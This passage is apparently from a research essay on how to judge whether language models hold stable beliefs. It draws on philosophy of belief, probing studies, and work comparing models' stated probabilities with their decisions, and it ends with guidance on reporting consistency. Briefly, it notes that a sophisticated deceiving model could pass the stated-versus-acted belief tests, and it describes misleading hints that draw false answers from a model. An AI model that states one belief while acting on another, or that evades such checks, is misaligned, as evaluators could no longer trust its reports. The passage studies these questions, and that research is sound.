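One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a model's answer does not depend on the wording, while no number of agreeing answers can prove it. An automated search looks for counterexamples directly, so its result seems the natural test of a belief that is supposed to underlie every answer.

The best evidence for this view is contradictions that recur. For example, SECA seemed to find steady but conflicting answers in GPT-4 on about a quarter of its questions. Noise can briefly hide a stable belief, but it doesn't explain why the same contradiction keeps appearing.

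However, the counterexample refutes only the claim that the model gives the same answer for every wording. To conclude that the model has no belief, we would also have to accept that a belief must produce the same answer under every wording, and by that standard most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents would have no belief either. We therefore need to know how inconsistent a believer can be.

### How much inconsistency a believer can have

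No finite thinker can be perfectly consistent. Checking 300 yes-or-no beliefs against each other by listing every combination of true and false would take 2³⁰⁰ lines, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) therefore requires only that a believer draw some, but not necessarily all, of the useful conclusions that follow from her beliefs, and that she sometimes remove inconsistencies.

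This standard excuses a model that misses a remote consequence of its answers, or gives four forecasts that do not quite satisfy Bayes' rule. It excuses the algebra example less, because the two wordings obviously ask for the same number. A violation should count more heavily against the claim that a model believes its answers when the link between the questions is easy to see.

Cherniak's standard also requires a believer to repair some of her contradictions, which neither rate measures. The follow-up test suggested earlier, in which testers show the model both of its answers, therefore also provides evidence about belief. The model behaves more like a believer who made a mistake if it settles on one answer and keeps it when the question is later reworded, but not if it agrees with whichever answer it saw last.

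Easy steps can add up to a hard one, as Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show with a short proof. Let q(A) be the probability someone gives to statement A. If A obviously entails B, then q(A) should be no higher than q(B). Now take a long chain of statements in which each obviously entails the next. Someone who respects every step has

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore also respects the entailment from the first statement to the last, even if it would take an expert hours to discover. With a single set of probabilities, nobody can respect all the obvious connections and miss the difficult ones.

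The same reasoning applies to a chain of rewordings. If a model answers the first and last wordings differently, it must also have answered some pair of neighbouring wordings differently, even if those two obviously mean the same thing. When the answers are probabilities, each change can be too small to look like a violation, yet thirty shifts of two percentage points can add up to 60 points.

Elga and Rayo conclude that a limited thinker may need several sets of probabilities, each active in different conditions. They build on Lewis, whose *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) gives an example from his life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which cannot all be true. Lewis explains that his beliefs were split into fragments that guided him in different situations and were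 never all active at once. When he put them together, he decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

By Lewis's preferred rule, someone believes a statement if it is true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed each of the three statements, but not all three joined together, because no fragment contained them all. He also accepts a stricter rule, which counts only statements that are true according to every fragment. Choosing between these rules resembles choosing between the typical and worst-case figures. A model that usually says p, but says something else under one kind of wording, believes p by the first rule but not by the second.

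Elga and Rayo use a crossword to show why a failure in one condition need not mean that a belief is missing. Two people must complete a word that has four blanks followed by MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other can't recall it while working on the puzzle, but would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word. Elga and Rayo therefore treat belief as the whole pattern of what information a person can use in different conditions. Similarly, a wording found by search may prevent a model from accessing a fact that it can access under most other wordings.

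This defence could excuse any failure if each failed wording counted as its own condition. Elga and Rayo want conditions broad enough to describe behaviour systematically, and testers can check whether a search has found such a condition. Suppose most of the search's confirmed failures come from wordings that put the question's main condition last. The testers then reword other questions the same way, producing 100 new wordings. If the answer changes on 60 of them, compared with 3 out of 100 neutral rewordings, the model behaves differently in a whole class of situations. If it changes on only 4, the original failures were probably isolated slips.

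If beliefs can be fragmented, it also matters whether a test asks both questions in the same conversation. Most consistency tests ask them separately, so the two answers never appear together in the model's context. Lewis could hold his three inconsistent beliefs because he did not consider them together. That explanation is much weaker for a model that states all three in one reply.

### Standards for beliefs inside a model

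Everything so far concerns a model's answers, which may not reflect its internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks statements as true or false, and give four standards for deciding whether it resembles a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

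| Standard | What it requires | What consistency rates can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that researchers read from the representation are mostly true where the model should know the answer | A minimum number of errors: if 10% of question pairs break a rule, at least 5% of the answers are wrong |
| Coherence | Rephrasing does not change the belief, and beliefs fit together logically | The average rate shows how well answers usually fit together, and the searched rate shows on how many questions this can fail |
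| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | Average rates for separate subjects can suggest where to look for a difference |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Neither rate tests this |

The claim in the first row needs an average rate, because a search selects pairs that contain errors. Both figures bear most directly on the coherence standard. Coherence comes in degrees, so one counterexample counts against a model without disqualifying it. On this point, Herrmann and Levinstein compare models with people, whose beliefs are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful.

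They also warn that coherence alone is not enough to identify a belief. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be just as coherent as one of what is true. A model that imitated one confident author would also pass many consistency checks.

When a search finds a rewording that changes an answer, the model's internal representation may have changed, which is a failure of coherence. Or the representation may have stayed the same while something else determined the reply, which is a failure of use. Researchers could try to tell these apart by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, and checking whether its result changes between the two wordings.

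The probe itself might fail. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test of probes that had classified simple statements with more than 80% accuracy. When the test added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. This would happen if the probes had picked up a representation that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

In a stricter test using probes, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate false statements from true ones and tested each probe on a subject left out of that probe's training. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. The team adds that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief, because generated documents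 have an unusual style that may leave its own trace.

### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the standard of use without looking inside the models. They used four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it received the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each five times.

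If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about whether a patient has a condition, its decision should provide no further information about that. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having the condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 20 patients, 10 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 80, 20 of whom have it. The chance of having the condition is then 50% for the patients it diagnosed and 25% for the rest, although their stated probability was the same. The model's decisions therefore reflect information that its stated probability left out.

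All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. The failures differed in size, which the team measured by how much the decision improved a prediction of the patient's true state:

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The stated probabilities were still clearly related to the decisions. As the probabilities rose, the models' choices should have shifted towards those that make more sense for a sick patient. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 others the data were consistent with no change at some steps. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly shifted the wrong way.

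A failure on the first test does not prove that the model holds a second, hidden belief, because its decision will also add information if its stated probability is a noisy report of one stable belief. Passing both tests would not prove that the model holds the belief it states, either. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute the stated belief, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

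The team also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. A patient's overall probability of illness should equal the average of the probabilities of illness given each possible value of another detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. A low rate of contradictions is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a model acts on what it says.

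### Beliefs that form during a conversation

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define beliefs as internal representations that emerge from an input, so a model may form a belief in response to the question it reads. They asked questions such as where an artist had worked, sometimes after a sentence that gave a false answer. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which turned those states into text. They then compared how often the true and false answers appeared in that text, with a score above zero meaning the true answer appeared more often.

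| Before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence that mentions the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| A sentence that asserts the false answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |

Even a neutral mention of the wrong answer shifted the balance. A rewording that adds a new name could do the same, so some contradictions found by automated search may involve a change in the model's internal state as well as its choice of words.

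To test whether these states affect the answer, the team strengthened the representation of the option that the model had not chosen. The output probabilities moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and option, compared with 50% by chance. Any movement in that direction counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same. The definition is also generous, since a model can represent an answer in order to reject it. But if beliefs form anew in each conversation, "the model believes p" can only mean that it tends to believe p across many conversations, so the relevant figure is again an average.

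Consistent answers may sometimes have no stable state behind them. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far, asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, and continued the original game without that question.

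The pick changed at least once in 94 to 100% of games. GPT-4o changed its pick on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, although a model acting as judge found no contradictions in its replies to the guesser. The other models changed their picks on 11 to 100% of turns. The researchers set the randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so random word choice is unlikely to be the main cause.

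The game is an extreme case, because the model has to remember an arbitrary choice it never wrote down. When its context included the choice, the problem disappeared. A fact that appears thousands of times in the training data is much more stable, so the drift does not suggest that GPT-4o's belief about the capital of France changes every few turns. It does show that a model can answer a series of questions consistently without having settled on anything.

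### Matching the figure to the claim

Arguments over which rate to use often mix up claims that need different evidence. "The model believes p" can mean that it usually says p, that no natural wording would change its answer, or that a user can depend on that answer.

| Claim about a fact p | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually says p | The average rate for p, over wordings from a stated source | Frequent changes in a random sample |
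| It holds p under any natural wording | A search for p whose strength testers have measured | One confirmed find that recurs when testers repeat the question |
| It has no settled view on p | The spread of answers over random wordings and repeats | A large majority for one answer |
| It says p in one kind of situation and not in another | Separate average rates for each kind | Similar rates in both |
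| Someone can rely on it for p when another person picks the wording | A search with that person's budget and access to the model | A confirmed find within that budget |

The average rate is the right figure for a claim about how consistently a model usually answers, and one contradiction found by a search barely affects it. A claim that the model always answers consistently should rest on the search result, because one valid exception disproves it even if a thousand other answers agree. A search alone doesn't show that a model is unsettled about a fact, since it can find a contradiction on one that the model gets right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

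In the last row, rewordings that fail the equivalence check can still matter. Suppose a salesman asks a model about a product while a customer watches. He can add a misleading hint or cite a nonexistent authority. The model's answer isn't inconsistent, because the question has changed, but the customer still hears something false. A search limited to faithful rewordings would underestimate the risk of such false answers.

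All five claims concern a single fact, whereas most published rates cover a whole test set. An average inconsistency of 3% doesn't show whether a model answers consistently about a particular drug interaction. To find out, testers have to ask about that interaction in many ways. If 29 wordings drawn at random from one source all produce the same answer, testers can be 95% confident that the model gives that answer to at least 90% of wordings from that source. If at least 16 of 20 wordings agree with the original answer, testers can rule out an even split, which would produce that much agreement only about 0.6% of the time.

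Test-set results are still useful as a starting point. Take the invented model with 100 facts from the opening section, in which 15 facts flip on 5% of rewordings and 5 flip on half. Its search found all of the 5 and 9 of the 15. For one fact chosen at random, the chances change as follows:

| Evidence about the fact | Chance that it flips on half of wordings | Chance that some wording flips it |
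|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| Ten random rewordings agree with the original | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| The ten agree, and the search also finds nothing | Under 0.01% | 4% |

Ten agreeing answers nearly rule out that the model is answering at random, but they only halve the chance that some wording would flip its answer. The automated search gives better evidence about whether such a wording exists, and that evidence would be stronger if the search missed fewer of the rare flips.

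### What to report

A consistency report should state where the questions and rewordings came from. It should also state how many questions the automated search could ask, what access it had to the model, and what share of its results people confirmed as real inconsistencies. It should give both the average inconsistency rate and the rate found by the search for the same questions.

For example, a developer might draw 500 factual questions from user conversations and have people reword each one once. The model's answer changes on 10 of them, an average rate of 2%. An automated search that uses only the model's replies then tries up to 200 rewordings of each question and reports contradictions on 60 questions. Two readers check all 60 and confirm 42, or 70%. The rate found by search is therefore 8.4%. Without the check, it would have been 12%.

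The developer can say that the model rarely changes its answer when people reword their questions. It can also say that someone with 200 attempts could change the model's answers to at least 42 of the 500 questions by rewording them without changing their meaning. It cannot say that the other 458 answers would stay the same under any rewording unless it has also measured how many contradictions the search misses.

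The developer should also publish the results for each question, with the number of wordings tried and the number that changed the answer. A hospital that cares about 40 drug interactions could then look up those 40 without assuming they resemble the rest.
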